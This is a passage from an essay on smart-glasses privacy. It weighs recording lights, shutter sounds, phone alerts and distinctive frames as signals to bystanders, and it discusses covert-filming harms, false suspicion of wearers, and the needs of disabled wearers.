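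Worn markers include clothing with a printed code, ultrasonic beacons and infrared lights. The guest who hates cameras would have to put one on before every dinner and, if it is visible, explain it to everyone at the table. Most markers work only if the glasses are built to respond to them. Some infrared lights dazzle the camera instead, which requires nobody's cooperation, but they could also ruin a picture the guest was happy to be in. In Seattle, 12 people were interested in a device that would block recording and six were not. Their interest depended on its price, its size, the effort involved and whether a phone app could do the job. One student said she was broke and would go up to the wearer instead.

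With wireless preferences, the guest sets "do not record me" once in a phone app, and the phone broadcasts it to any glasses nearby. This is much less work. An assistant that picked up the signal could stop offering photos of that table. To photograph the others, however, it would have to match the signal to a face. The guest could register their face, but Denning and colleagues point out that this may leak as much private information as it protects. The child and the waiter may also be unable to send the signal, since the child probably has no phone and the waiter's may be in a locker.

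Permission requests go from the glasses to the phones of the people in view. The users rated them 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy but 2.6 for convenience, and one imagined having to deal with a hundred people at a tourist site. Six friends at a table could manage the requests, but they could also ask each other aloud.

All the methods that depend on the glasses' cooperation need manufacturers to agree on a common signal and build it in. Meta's dominance may make this easier, since it could cover most of the market alone, but the guest still couldn't tell whether the pair across the table came from another company. In 2014, European regulators were already proposing "privacy proxies", which would manage a person's preferences whenever they came near a sensor, and "sticky policies", which are rules attached to the data itself. A sticky policy could stop the absent friend from posting the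 birthday picture from their phone, but only if the phone and every app on it enforced the rule.

Someone also has to decide whether the glasses must act on a refusal signal from a bystander's phone. If they don't have to, the signal is only a request, but a mandatory signal could let a stranger switch off the camera that a blind wearer is using to find the exit. A sensible rule would probably let a refusal block capture but still allow processing on the glasses, as long as they kept nothing.

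Wang and colleagues propose varying the protection by place: visible signals in public, negotiation in offices and similar settings, and automatic shut-off where people undress. They have not tested this. A restaurant would be a hard case because it is a public place for the child at the next table but close to a private party for the guests. In 2014, Denning and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with an auditorium, which can host a children's play one evening and an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting the next at the same coordinates. They suggested that invitations could include a recording policy.

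Such a rule would suit the birthday dinner. With a line such as "no camera glasses at the table, please", the host does the asking instead of the guest, and is in a much better position to do it. The restaurant could protect its staff and other people's children in the same way with a notice at the door. Without such rules, the guest has to speak up, which one of the glasses users thought was the best method anyway: "Just tell the glasses wearer 'don't record me'". To do that, the guest has to know that the glasses have a camera and that it is on.

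## How lights and sounds warn people

A guest who wants to say "don't record me" first has to know that somebody is recording. With a phone, the raised arm usually makes this clear. Smart glasses need a recording signal instead, meaning a light, sound or other cue that alerts bystanders to capture. To protect anyone, the signal has to pass five tests:

- People nearby have to notice it, including those who aren't looking at the wearer.
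- They have to understand what it means.
- It has to be true, so that it appears whenever the glasses capture something and never when they don't.
- It has to be hard to defeat, even for a wearer who wants to record in secret.
- It has to come early enough for someone to object.

Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association, cites a representative survey in which 82% of respondents thought it important that glasses clearly mark a recording, and 76% didn't want others to record them with smart glasses at all. At least 58% therefore hold both views, and they presumably want a signal so that they can do something about the recording.

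### Meta's white light

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front of the frame. Meta says the light blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video, and that the wearer can't switch it off. The company says it tested how bright the light had to be to show up in daylight, and chose white as the best combination of "visibility and experience". Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*, a product page, advertises it as "a light you can't miss".

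Investigators at Hamburg's data protection authority judged the glasses' light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, PPC Land reports, and useful only to people who stand close and look directly at the frame. On the 2023 model, the light flashes for about one second when the wearer takes a photo. During a video, it alternates between dim and bright, while the light on the newer model alternates between off and bright, which the investigators found somewhat easier to see.

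People are much more likely to notice a long signal than a short one. Suppose a guest glances at the wearer's face for two seconds out of every twenty, and always sees the light if it is on during a glance. This guest will notice any video longer than about twenty seconds, but has only a 15% chance of seeing a one-second flash. With four such guests, the chance that at least one sees the flash is about 48%, but that guest may be the friend who doesn't mind being recorded. These invented figures overstate the chance of noticing, because everyone is looking at the cake when the assistant is most likely to offer a photo.

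When Facebook launched its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, the Irish and Italian authorities asked the company to demonstrate that the light worked, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2021). Five years later, the summary by the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities still mentions a lack of comprehensive field tests.

Some evidence on whether people understand the light comes from wearers. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos, reports that people who wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses found the light too subtle in daylight and pointed out that recording lights are usually red. Meta argues that people know such lights from laptops and older video cameras, but many of those cameras also had red lights. *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024) also studied wearers and concluded that unfamiliar signals put the burden on the wearer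 and require bystanders to trust that person. However, wearers can only guess what others have seen. Gao and colleagues make this point about a two-week diary study, which collected wearers' accounts of bystanders and did not directly measure how often bystanders detected anything.

Meta advises wearers to show other people how the light works, which is good advice for a dinner table. The demonstration also tells people that the glasses have a camera, and knowing that is probably more useful to them than the light itself.

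On newer models, the light stays off when the wearer asks the AI a question, so a guest who sees no light can't conclude that the glasses have captured nothing.

A physical cover over the lens would remove this doubt. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites a study by Koelle and colleagues in which participants strongly preferred camera shutters to lights, because they could see that something was blocking the lens. People also don't have to learn what a closed shutter means. But an assistant that watches for a birthday cake needs the shutter open all evening, and bystanders can tell from an open shutter only that the camera might be on.

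For photos, the light also comes too late. It blinks as the glasses take the picture, so the guest who avoids cameras can't move out of the frame but can ask the wearer to delete the photo. During a video, the guest can still prevent most of the footage by asking the wearer to stop two seconds in.

### The trade in disabling the light

In October 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable the recording light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). The glasses already blocked the camera if a wearer taped over the light, but the hobbyist got around this by changing the hardware. The glasses otherwise worked normally.

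The Hamburg investigators found cheaper ways to hide the recording light. The safeguard depends on a light sensor, and certain stickers and paints let in enough daylight to pass the sensor's check while blocking the signal. The software also checked for a cover only when a video started, so a wearer could start filming and then cover the light.

Meta responded to tampering in July 2026 with an update that 9to5Google's *Meta fixed its smart glasses privacy light problem* describes as mandatory. The update disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light. Meta also says it removes advertisements for tampering services, may ban the accounts behind them and takes legal action against sellers. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reports that people can no longer get around the light by covering it. The Hamburg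 authority did at least part of its testing before the update, so its findings about stickers and late covering may be out of date, but a software update would not make the light easier to see in sunshine.

何 (2026), in *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益*, reports that stickers for blocking the recording light were still available on Amazon's Indian site in October, and that one advertisement recommended them for secretly recording business meetings. The fact that they were on sale doesn't mean they still work.

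PCWPlus' *Letakaráskor leállhat a Samsung okosszemüvegének kamerája* reports that Samsung's glasses can similarly detect a covered light and shut off the camera. They also have a second light inside the frame, for the wearer, and stop recording when the wearer takes them off. *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)* (Simons, 2026) reports that Samsung executive James Choi described both features to the company's own newsroom. These features could prevent accidents as well as abuse. A wearer who sees the inner light may notice a mistaken capture at once. Glasses that stop recording when taken off would probably not have filmed the wearer's partner from a bedside table, as Meta's did in the case from Nairobi.

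The update is useful because it makes casual secret recording harder, although a determined voyeur can still buy a hidden camera without a light. It could also disable the camera for some honest wearers if the software mistakes a deep scratch for tampering, and a blind wearer would lose more than most. Tampering matters less for suggested photos. At the birthday dinner, the wearer hasn't tampered with the light and it works as Meta intended, but the guests aren't looking at it.

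### "LED fatigue"

Meta leaves the light off for AI questions, and may do so for super sensing, because it worries that people would grow used to the light. The worry is reasonable, since people stop noticing a humming fridge, and a light also becomes less informative the more often it comes on. Suppose a pair of glasses takes 15 photos in a day, the assistant uses the camera another 285 times, and the same light comes on for both. A bystander who suspects a photo each time the light comes on would be right only one time in twenty.

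However, the trouble comes from using one signal for both sensing and capture, and designers could separate them. A photo takes an instant, so people have to notice the signal every time. Sensing can last all evening, so they need to notice its signal only once, ideally when they sit down, and forgetting the light afterwards does little harm. Glasses could show a steady light in one colour for sensing and a bright blink in another for capture. The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta already does something like this, with a dim glow when the assistant uses the camera and a brighter flash for photos. But even the flash is barely visible, so the dimmer glow won't help many people.

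It is also unclear how strong the fatigue would be. In its 2025 policy paper, Meta wrote only that people "could stop noticing" the light. A steady light would have another drawback for the company, because it would keep reminding everyone nearby that the camera was on, and some would ask the wearer to take the glasses off.

### Sounds for people who aren't looking

A shutter click can reach people who aren't looking at the glasses, such as the guest watching the candles or the waiter whose back is turned. Most people recognise the sound because phones and older cameras make it. People are therefore more likely to notice and understand a click than a recording light.

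Background noise limits how far away people can hear a warning click. Sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a click that measures 65 decibels at one metre, a little louder than normal conversation, is down to 53 at four metres. In a busy restaurant at 70 decibels or more, people at the next table would probably miss it. At a funeral or a school play, the same click would disturb people. Deaf people and people wearing headphones won't hear it in either setting. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators* covers problems like these, including those of bystanders who temporarily can't see or hear well, and explores signals that use more than one sense.

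A click also lasts only a fraction of a second, and someone who hears it may not know whose device made it. It cannot indicate continuous sensing unless the glasses repeat it every few seconds.

Meta's glasses make a shutter sound, but it is meant for the wearer. When asked about a loud one, Meta said it was "simply not practical" to make the sound carry. Meta is right that reaching people at a distance is impractical, because a click for other people would need another speaker or a buzzer in an already crowded frame. But the people most likely to be photographed are often just across the table, where they could hear a fairly quiet click.

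Samsung has announced lights and automatic shut-offs as protections, but no sound to alert bystanders. A smaller brand may have one, but Meta sells the great majority of smart glasses without a display, so bystanders today can generally expect to hear nothing when someone photographs them.

### Shutter sounds in Japan and South Korea

Two countries have long experience with phones that make a sound whenever they take a photo. In Japan, camera phones went on sale around 2000, and people soon began to worry about secret photos, especially up women's skirts on trains and escalators. Phone companies responded by selling handsets whose shutter sound the owner couldn't turn off. This is an industry practice, not a legal requirement, and Apple also adopted it for the iPhones it sells in Japan.

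South Korea's approach was more formal. In 2004, with the government's encouragement, a standards body called the Telecommunications Technology Association set a standard that camera phones should make a sound of 60 to 68 decibels when taking a photo, even in silent mode. This standard is also voluntary, but manufacturers have followed it.

It is hard to tell whether the shutter sound has prevented much illegal filming. Human Rights Watch found that illegal-filming cases in South Korea rose from 585 in 2008 to 6,615 in 2017, although the shutter-sound standard was in place throughout. The rise doesn't prove the sound useless, because smartphones spread during those years, victims may have become more willing to report, and many offenders used hidden cameras instead of phones. Nobody counts the people who decided not to film because their phone would have clicked. A determined offender can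 avoid the sound with a silent camera app or a phone from abroad, so any benefit probably comes from deterring people who act on impulse.

The sound also annoys people who have nothing to hide. In a 2023 online poll by South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, about 85% of 3,851 respondents wanted phone owners to be able to turn it off. People wearing glasses that click would probably want the same option. But a click would protect bystanders more on glasses than it does on a phone, because people can usually see a phone pointed at them.

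### A click that announces mistakes

A phone camera usually clicks because its owner pressed a button, but glasses that suggest photos could also click because the software mistook a nod for approval. If the wearer was only nodding along to a story, everyone at the table would look up and assume that the wearer had secretly taken a picture.

A shutter click is most useful to bystanders when the glasses take a picture by mistake. Without the click, nobody would know about the picture, including the wearer. Once alerted, the wearer can apologise and delete it. The click is also bad publicity for the company that makes the glasses, because it reveals each error to the people most likely to object.

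The hypothetical assistant would make about six mistaken shutter clicks a day if it took photos without asking, and about two a week if it asked first. Even two a week may be too many for a wearer who spends the week in meetings.

In Horvitz's terms, the click raises C, which measures how bad an unwanted photo is for the wearer. If embarrassment raises C from 4 to 10, the assistant should take a photo without asking only when the probability that the wearer wants it is above 0.99, up from 0.975. This gives the designer a selfish reason to be careful, because mistakes now hurt the wearer as well as the people in the picture.

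Unfortunately, the designer can also bring C back down to 4 by silencing the click. This is much easier than improving the software, and wearers will like the product better. The glasses still take mistaken photos, but fewer people complain because fewer know about them. If only one company kept the click, its errors would be more noticeable than its competitors', so an audible signal is unlikely to last unless a law or common standard requires it of every company.

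### Before the photo or after it

A click after the photo is easy to make accurate, because the software can play it only when it has stored a picture. But by then a bystander can only ask for the photo to be deleted. A sound beforehand, such as three short beeps, gives bystanders time to move out of view and the wearer time to cancel an unwanted photo. However, it also makes everybody stop and look at the camera, which spoils a candid picture, and the delay may make the wearer miss a brief moment, such as someone blowing out candles.

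Designers could let the glasses capture the moment and still give people a chance to object by holding the picture in temporary memory. The glasses would photograph the candles, play the sound, and delete the picture ten seconds later unless the wearer confirmed it. A guest could object before the glasses stored anything permanently. Asking for a second confirmation should also catch many misread nods, since the software would have to make two errors in a row. It wouldn't catch them all, since the Amazon Echo in Portland made four errors in a row. The wearer would also have more work, and a shy guest might still say nothing.

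The glasses could instead say "taking a photo" aloud. Speech can convey things a click can't, such as "this camera stays on", and anyone who knows the language will understand it. But it takes longer than a click and interrupts more, and people don't always notice it, as the couple in Portland found.

The glasses could also require the wearer to speak. If they ignored nods and murmurs and took a picture only after a clear "take the photo", people at the table would hear the command just before the picture was taken. This needs no new hardware, but it would bring back the awkwardness that participants in Google's workshop wanted to avoid, and people who can't speak clearly would need another method.

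The right signal may depend on the place. An expert quoted in UC Today's *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* proposes a brighter light in general and suggests that an audible notice could be justified in hospitals and changing areas. The expert also argues that "the less visible the camera becomes, the more visible the warning must be". Choosing a signal for a hospital ward is difficult because patients there have a strong claim both to a warning and to quiet.

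### Alerts on bystanders' phones

For devices too small to carry a clear visual signal, the Berlin Group has suggested broadcasting a wireless one. A bystander's phone could pick it up over Bluetooth and display a message. Only this method could give bystanders all the information that matters, such as whether the glasses are sensing or capturing and where the pictures go. The alert could arrive as the guests sit down, and a phone that vibrates or reads text aloud would make it accessible to deaf and blind people.

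Many people would still miss a phone alert. The child and the waiter may not have phones with them, and most of the guests' phones are in pockets or bags. If people have to opt in, the alerts will mainly reach those who already worry about smart glasses. Bluetooth also passes through walls, so people in the next room could get warnings about a camera that can't see them. On a crowded train with twenty pairs of glasses, people would soon tire of the alerts and turn them off.

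The broadcast creates a privacy risk for wearers too. If a pair of glasses always sent the same identifier, a shop could recognise a returning wearer. According to the G7 summary, European regulators have recommended that connected devices use random identifiers to prevent this kind of tracking.

Detection apps work without the manufacturer's help. Nearby Glasses, an Android app that appeared in early 2026, scans for the codes that identify a Bluetooth device's manufacturer and warns the user when it finds one from a company that makes smart glasses. A company may use the same code for other products, so a virtual reality headset can also set off the warning.

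Make Tech Easier describes a cruder method that uses a general Bluetooth scanner, which shows signals but not which of them come from glasses. The user walks toward the suspected wearer and then away, checking whether a signal gets stronger and then weaker. If one does, it probably comes from smart glasses, unless the person is carrying another Bluetooth device. Because so many people carry a phone, a watch or earbuds, the method is nearly useless in a restaurant.

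Even an app that correctly identified every pair of smart glasses would not detect whether they were recording. The wearer might only be listening to music. A bystander who treats the warning as proof of recording will often be wrong and may accuse an innocent wearer.

Detecting smart glasses makes more sense in an exam hall, where candidates have few good reasons to wear any connected device. An invigilator who finds one doesn't need to know whether it is recording. Nam (2026), in *Growing distrust on AI glasses poses dilemma for device makers*, reports six cases involving smart glasses in South Korean national qualification exams this year. The cases prompted the authorities to develop Bluetooth detectors.

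### What European regulators recommend

In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Rijo notes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (2026) that the statement is preliminary and doesn't bind any particular company.

The board proposes several signals, which SmarterArticles describes as lights visible in many lighting conditions, sounds such as a shutter click, commands the wearer must speak, opt-in phone alerts, and frames that look different from ordinary glasses. The signals should be difficult or impossible for wearers to disable, and glasses shouldn't record while the indicator is covered. According to the footnotes, people with visual impairments may not see a light, and others could mistake a white one for a reflection or sun glare. Anu Talus,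 the board's chair, wants warnings that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date", according to the EDPB.

None of the five proposals passes every test:

| Signal | Noticed | Understood | True | Hard to defeat | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter light | By people looking at the wearer | Once people learn the code | If it also covers AI questions | Fairly, with tamper detection | For video, but not for a photo |
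| Shutter click | Nearby, unless the room is noisy | By most people | Yes, for photos | Only if software can't mute it and nobody can muffle it | Only for deletion |
| Spoken command | Within earshot | By anyone who knows the language | Unless the software mishears | Only if no silent command works | Barely |
| Phone alert | By people with a phone at hand and alerts on | Yes | If the maker reports accurately | Depends on the software | Yes |
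| Distinctive frame | By most people who can see | Once the design is familiar | Shows a camera, not whether it is on | Only if every maker adopts it | Yes |

The distinctive frame may be the most useful idea on the list for an assistant that makes suggestions. Such an assistant senses for hours before it offers a photo, so a guest gains more from learning at the start that the glasses have a camera than from seeing a flash at the end. The guest can then ask the wearer what the glasses do. A distinctive frame also needs no power and still works if the software fails.

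A conspicuous camera would be unpopular with manufacturers, who have spent years making the glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, and some blind wearers may not want to stand out. People would also have to learn to recognise the design, as they once did with security cameras. But combined with an audible click, it would warn guests at the birthday dinner fairly well. They would see the camera as they sat down and hear each photo being taken, including any the wearer took by mistake.

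## What mistaken recording costs people

A guest at the birthday dinner may not realise that the glasses are recording, or may believe that they are when they aren't. In the table below, "recording" means capture.

| | Guest believes the glasses are recording | Guest believes they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| They are recording | The guest can hide, object or smile. The wearer may have to explain or delete. | The guest can't object, and pays later if the picture spreads. The wearer pays if the guest finds out. |
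| They aren't recording | The guest is uneasy for no reason. The wearer faces an accusation that is hard to disprove. | Nobody pays anything. |

When a guest at a friend's party correctly believes that the glasses are recording, the harm is usually small. A guest who dislikes cameras has to duck or speak up, and the wearer may lose a picture, but the two of them can settle the matter on the spot.

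When the glasses record a guest without the guest knowing, the recording doesn't spoil the evening, and any harm comes later. If the glasses record by mistake, the wearer may not know either.

Wrongly suspecting that someone's smart glasses are recording causes problems immediately. A guest goes quiet, parents at the next table ask to move, and the wearer has to prove that no picture exists. An empty gallery might not convince the parents, who may know that a picture can reach a server without appearing in the gallery.

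For most of an evening with guests, the glasses probably won't be recording and nobody will think they are. But if the glasses make suggestions, a guest who correctly believes that no picture exists may still object to the software writing down what they drank.

### Explaining an accidental photo

Suppose the wearer nods at a friend's story during a birthday dinner, the glasses register the nod as approval to take a photo, and the guest on the friend's left notices the recording light. The wearer truthfully says it was an accident, though someone who had taken the photo on purpose would say the same thing. Old friends will usually believe the wearer, but a waiter who met the wearer an hour ago has less reason to.

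Showing the guest the picture and deleting it in front of them is more convincing than any explanation. But it briefly embarrasses everyone, and a copy may remain on a server.

Distrust can persist after the picture is deleted. A guest who learns that the glasses sometimes misread a nod will reasonably wonder whether they were recorded at earlier dinners. The wearer may also lose trust in the device. After the Amazon Echo in Portland sent out a private conversation, the woman it had recorded told a local television station that she would never plug it in again.

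It is less clear what a wearer should do if they find an accidental photo of a guest the next morning. If nobody else has seen it, deleting it removes most of the harm, and telling the guest may only worry them. But the guest might want to know before agreeing to sit opposite someone wearing the glasses again. Telling them seems right if they are a friend, though the wearer has no practical way to tell a family who sat at the next table.

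EFF advises wearers to check with friends and family before recording at a social gathering. This can't prevent an accidental capture, but it makes apologizing for one easier, because guests who have already heard what the glasses do are more likely to believe it was an accident.

### Once something has been sent

An apology can repair much less once a picture or message has been sent. If the assistant misreads a nod and sends the absent friend its line about Ruth and her glass of water, the wearer can write again to say the message means nothing. But a correction draws attention to the water, and one like "Ignore that, she's only driving" also makes another claim about Ruth, which may be false.

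Some messaging apps let the sender withdraw a message, but this helps only if the friend hasn't read it. The harm also depends on who receives the message. A tactful friend can delete a picture and forget it, while a group chat may include Ruth's manager. The couple in Portland were lucky that the employee who received their conversation called to warn them.

When a wearer sends a message based on a mistaken recording, the people it describes usually suffer more than the wearer does. If the message suggests that a woman is pregnant, for example, she may spend weeks answering questions about it, while the wearer is embarrassed for an evening.

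### What women filmed in secret have described

The worst documented harms come from deliberate covert filming, not mistaken capture, but they show what can happen when glasses record people without their knowledge and the footage reaches a large audience.

Toluwa Omitowoju learned that a man had filmed her with Meta's glasses when friends, and people she hadn't talked to in years, sent her the video. She estimated that it had "probably over 200,000" views and said, "I had no say," according to CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Woman's Date Secretly Filmed Their Night With Meta Glasses* (2026) reports that Courtney McAnuff "felt super violated" after her date filmed their time together and posted it online.

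A woman in Texas politely turned a man down, mentioning a recent break-up, and he posted the conversation to an Instagram account with about 100,000 followers. "I thought it was a genuine interaction," she said afterwards, in tears, according to the Star-Telegram.

All three women were dealing directly with the man who filmed them. The Texas woman's complaint is partly about deception, because she thought the man's approach was sincere and told a stranger something personal to let him down gently. A guest whom the glasses photograph by accident hasn't been deceived in this way. But if the picture spreads, the people who see it won't know or care that the glasses took it after misreading a nod.

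*Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* (Cole, 2026) reports on a preprint by University of Sydney researchers who studied such videos more systematically. The preprint describes men who approach women in shops, outside cafés or on the way home from a bar, deliver a pickup line and often keep going after a refusal.

The researchers analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026, all linked to pickup-artist communities. Viewers left abusive comments on about 43% of them, and some revealed the woman's personal details. Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, writes that 60% of the videos involved potential harassment, but the University of Sydney's own account, *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026), gives that figure only for a subset of covert videos. Because the researchers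 looked for pickup videos, neither percentage shows how common this behaviour is among the millions of people who own the glasses.

The practice is common enough for institutions to respond. In October 2025, the University of San Francisco warned of a man in Ray-Ban Meta glasses who was approaching women on and around campus, according to Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included*. Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026) reports that Paris prosecutors are investigating complaints that men filmed women this way and made money from the videos. Instagram told Hong that it removes harassing content, and it has disabled several accounts with millions of followers.

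Staff are also at risk. In CIVICUS Lens' *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026), Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, mentions that online pranksters and abusive customers target workers. The waiter at the birthday dinner could reasonably worry about this whenever a customer wears the glasses.

### How a few wearers bring suspicion on the rest

Most wearers have never filmed anyone covertly, but a stranger can't tell which ones have. Suppose one in 200 of the wearers who approach a woman in the street is filming her for the internet, and she thinks appearing in such a video would be 500 times as bad as the awkwardness of walking away. The expected harm of staying to talk is then 500/200, or 2.5 times that of walking away, so it is sensible for her to leave even though 199 of the 200 wearers aren't filming her for the internet.

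She and the 199 wearers who weren't filming have all acted reasonably. A recording light that people could trust would help both sides. If it exposed nine in ten covert filmers, only about one in 2,000 wearers whose light stayed off would be filming. The expected harm from staying would fall to about 0.25, so she could stay and talk.

These numbers are invented, but they show why honest wearers have so much to lose from the trade in disabling the recording light. Each report of a disabled light gives bystanders less reason to trust that an unlit one means the glasses aren't recording. Meta's measures against tampering therefore protect its customers' reputations as well as bystanders, if people hear about the measures and believe they work.

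Some people rely on apps to detect smart glasses. Hong reports more than 100,000 downloads of Nearby Glasses, whose developer calls the approach imperfect. The app may lead a nervous user on a train to suspect a specific person instead of feeling vaguely worried.

### Confrontations since 2012

Strangers confronted people wearing smart glasses before most people had heard of the devices. In July 2012, Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who had worn computerised eyewear for decades, wrote that employees at a McDonald's in Paris had tried to pull the glasses off his head and then pushed him out. He said he had shown them a doctor's letter. McDonald's said its staff denied any physical altercation.

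Mann said that his glasses normally overwrote each image after processing it, but that the damage stopped this and left him with pictures of the people involved. If he is right, staff who were apparently trying to prevent recording caused the glasses to keep the pictures.

The two best-known Google Glass cases took place in San Francisco in 2014. Sarah Slocum, a technology writer, said a man in a bar ripped the glasses from her face and that she had started filming only after people insulted her. A few months later, a woman pulled a pair off Kyle Russell, a reporter walking home from a protest, and smashed them on the ground.

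Anger at Google Glass wearers mostly took the form of insults, refusals at the door and damaged property. People now remember strangers constantly punching wearers in the face, but Novak (2026), in *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*, looked for a proper example and couldn't find one. By one account, the only punch in the Slocum case came from a friend of hers.

Slocum's story, like Mann's, is hard to place in one box of the table. If her account is accurate, the glasses weren't recording when the hostility began, and the hostility led her to record. A 2026 video from San Diego, in which a man grabs at the glasses of an influencer he accuses of filming people and then talks him into leaving, is easier to classify. The glasses were probably recording, so the man was objecting to real capture rather than acting on a false suspicion.

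The clearest case of false suspicion is in The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026). A correspondent writes that he lost the charging case for a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and then wore them, without power, as plain sunglasses. At an outdoor performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* in summer 2026, a young actor's parent accused him of secretly filming the play. He has felt creepy wearing the glasses ever since.

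The incident also affected the parent, who worried about a child on stage and couldn't have known that the glasses were dead. An explanation doesn't always help. Help Net Security describes a client at a Manhattan beauty salon who found her aesthetician wearing Ray-Ban Metas. The aesthetician told her the batteries weren't charged, but she still felt uneasy. A client on a treatment table can't check whether such an answer is true, and has a great deal to lose if it isn't.

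### Seven days with the glasses

Incidents that reach the news tend to be unusual. *SpeechLess* (Kim, Jadeja and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary days. Its eight participants, a mix of researchers, software engineers and students, were asked to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for at least six hours a day for a week. They logged their experiences and gave an interview at the end.

Five wearers reported that bystanders wrongly thought they were recording. Six said the unfamiliar glasses and spoken questions drew so much attention that they hesitated to use the assistant. Nobody reported being attacked or thrown out. For most wearers, then, suspicion may usually lead to being stared at and using the glasses less.

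One participant who wasn't recording bystanders said, "People kept staring when the light blinked", but admitted that this might have been only a feeling. The glasses were the first Ray-Ban Meta model, whose light also comes on when the assistant uses the camera. Anyone who stared had noticed the light, as its designers intended, but couldn't tell from it whether the wearer was taking a photo or asking the assistant a question.

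The figure of five out of eight is unreliable. The paper also reports that nine participants avoided speaking aloud, in a group of eight, so some of its tallies may count remarks instead of people. The study also relied on wearers' impressions of what strangers were thinking. It provides reasonable evidence that wearers feel suspected, but weaker evidence of how often strangers actually suspect them.

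Kim and colleagues responded by designing an assistant that needs fewer words. It remembers earlier requests, so a wearer at their usual bus stop can just say "bus?" or press a button. This would spare the wearer some stares today, but people nearby might become more suspicious of someone who silently taps the frame.

### People who can't just take them off

Many wearers have prescription lenses in their smart glasses. When someone objects to the glasses, sighted wearers with a spare pair can usually end the argument by switching, but those without one would be unable to see who was talking for the rest of a dinner. As more venues ban the glasses, wearers who need prescription lenses have to plan ahead. DEF CON, a hacker conference, allowed no exceptions to its ban in 2026 and reminded people with prescription pairs to pack "non-violating eyewear", according to Ars Technica's *As demand for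 Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026).

Ordinary glasses can replace smart glasses for someone who is short-sighted, but not for a blind wearer who uses the camera to read a menu. *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises a letter about such patients that Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote to the *Guardian* in August 2026. Most people who buy Ray-Ban Metas from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty, and one customer who can barely read uses them for labels and letters. After a week of headlines about "pervert glasses", his patients had begun to worry that strangers would think the worst of them.

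This is one optometrist's impression of his own customers, who are surely not typical buyers. But the worry makes sense. Even if no stranger ever says a word, a patient who leaves the glasses at home to avoid suspicion loses the help they bought them for. Strangers may give someone with a white cane the benefit of the doubt, but a person who can't read the small print on a packet of tablets looks like any other wearer.

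Aestumanda (2026), a disabled blogger, describes a use very similar to the birthday dinner. With the glasses, the blogger became the family photographer for the first time and took pictures of a goddaughter's graduation celebration in a restaurant. "I was not spying on strangers," the blogger writes. Other diners may well have been in the background, and some might have minded. But if a rule or a glare stops the blogger from using the glasses, the blogger has no other way to photograph the occasion, whereas most guests could use a phone.

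A removable lens cover would help some of these people. The short-sighted guest could keep the glasses on with the camera visibly blocked. A blind wearer would have to take the cover off to read the menu, but could put it back on when the food arrived. Gizmodo criticised Meta for launching its newest line without offering a lens cover.

### Whether people act differently near the glasses

If the guests suspect the glasses are recording, they may also be less open with one another, whether or not they are right. They may tell fewer stories, drink less or avoid the wearer's end of the table.

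This cost is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The studies of smart glasses covered so far asked people how they felt or what they would do, and none compared conversations with and without the glasses present. A study of MeMic, a wearable speech recorder, comes fairly close to the question. Gao and colleagues report that, on some measures of privacy and social fear, its 150 participants preferred recording triggered by speech to continuous recording, but they judged the device from videos and did not talk to anyone wearing it.

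Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026), in *Black Mirror?*, studied spontaneous social media reactions to the Looki L1, a small body-worn camera that records automatically. It saves short clips when it detects a meaningful change in the wearer's surroundings, and AI turns them into a searchable record of the day. The researchers collected 5,053 comments posted between August and December 2025, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese. They used software to group the comments by topic, then read a sample from each group.

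Many commenters in both languages compared the camera to *Black Mirror* or *1984*. Others thought it would help people with dementia. Some worried about bystanders' consent, while others wrote that "we gave up privacy years ago". Commenters writing in Chinese more often mentioned employers exploiting their workers and government surveillance.

In some of the English comments, people looked forward to using the record against partners, friends or colleagues who deny what they said. "The amount of arguments I could win," wrote one. Such a record could protect someone whose partner lies to them. But a guest who knows that the wearer can search the record of last month's dinner for an exact quotation has a reason to be careful, even among people they like.

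Ma and colleagues studied video comments about a single product, and these can't show how guests would actually react to someone wearing it. Most of the commenters had probably never met a wearer, and people who comment on gadget videos tend to have stronger opinions than people who scroll past.

Cameras don't always change behaviour, even when everyone knows about them. When the Washington, D.C., police gave body cameras to roughly half of more than 2,000 officers, chosen at random, researchers found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. Police work is different from a party with friends, but the result is a reason not to assume that the guests would talk less freely around a camera.

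An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could invite groups of friends to dinner and give one guest in each ordinary glasses, camera glasses with the lens visibly covered, or camera glasses with the lens open. Afterwards, they could ask everyone what they had held back. Comparing the groups with covered and open lenses would separate the effect of possible recording from the effect of disliking the product.

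### Will people get used to them?

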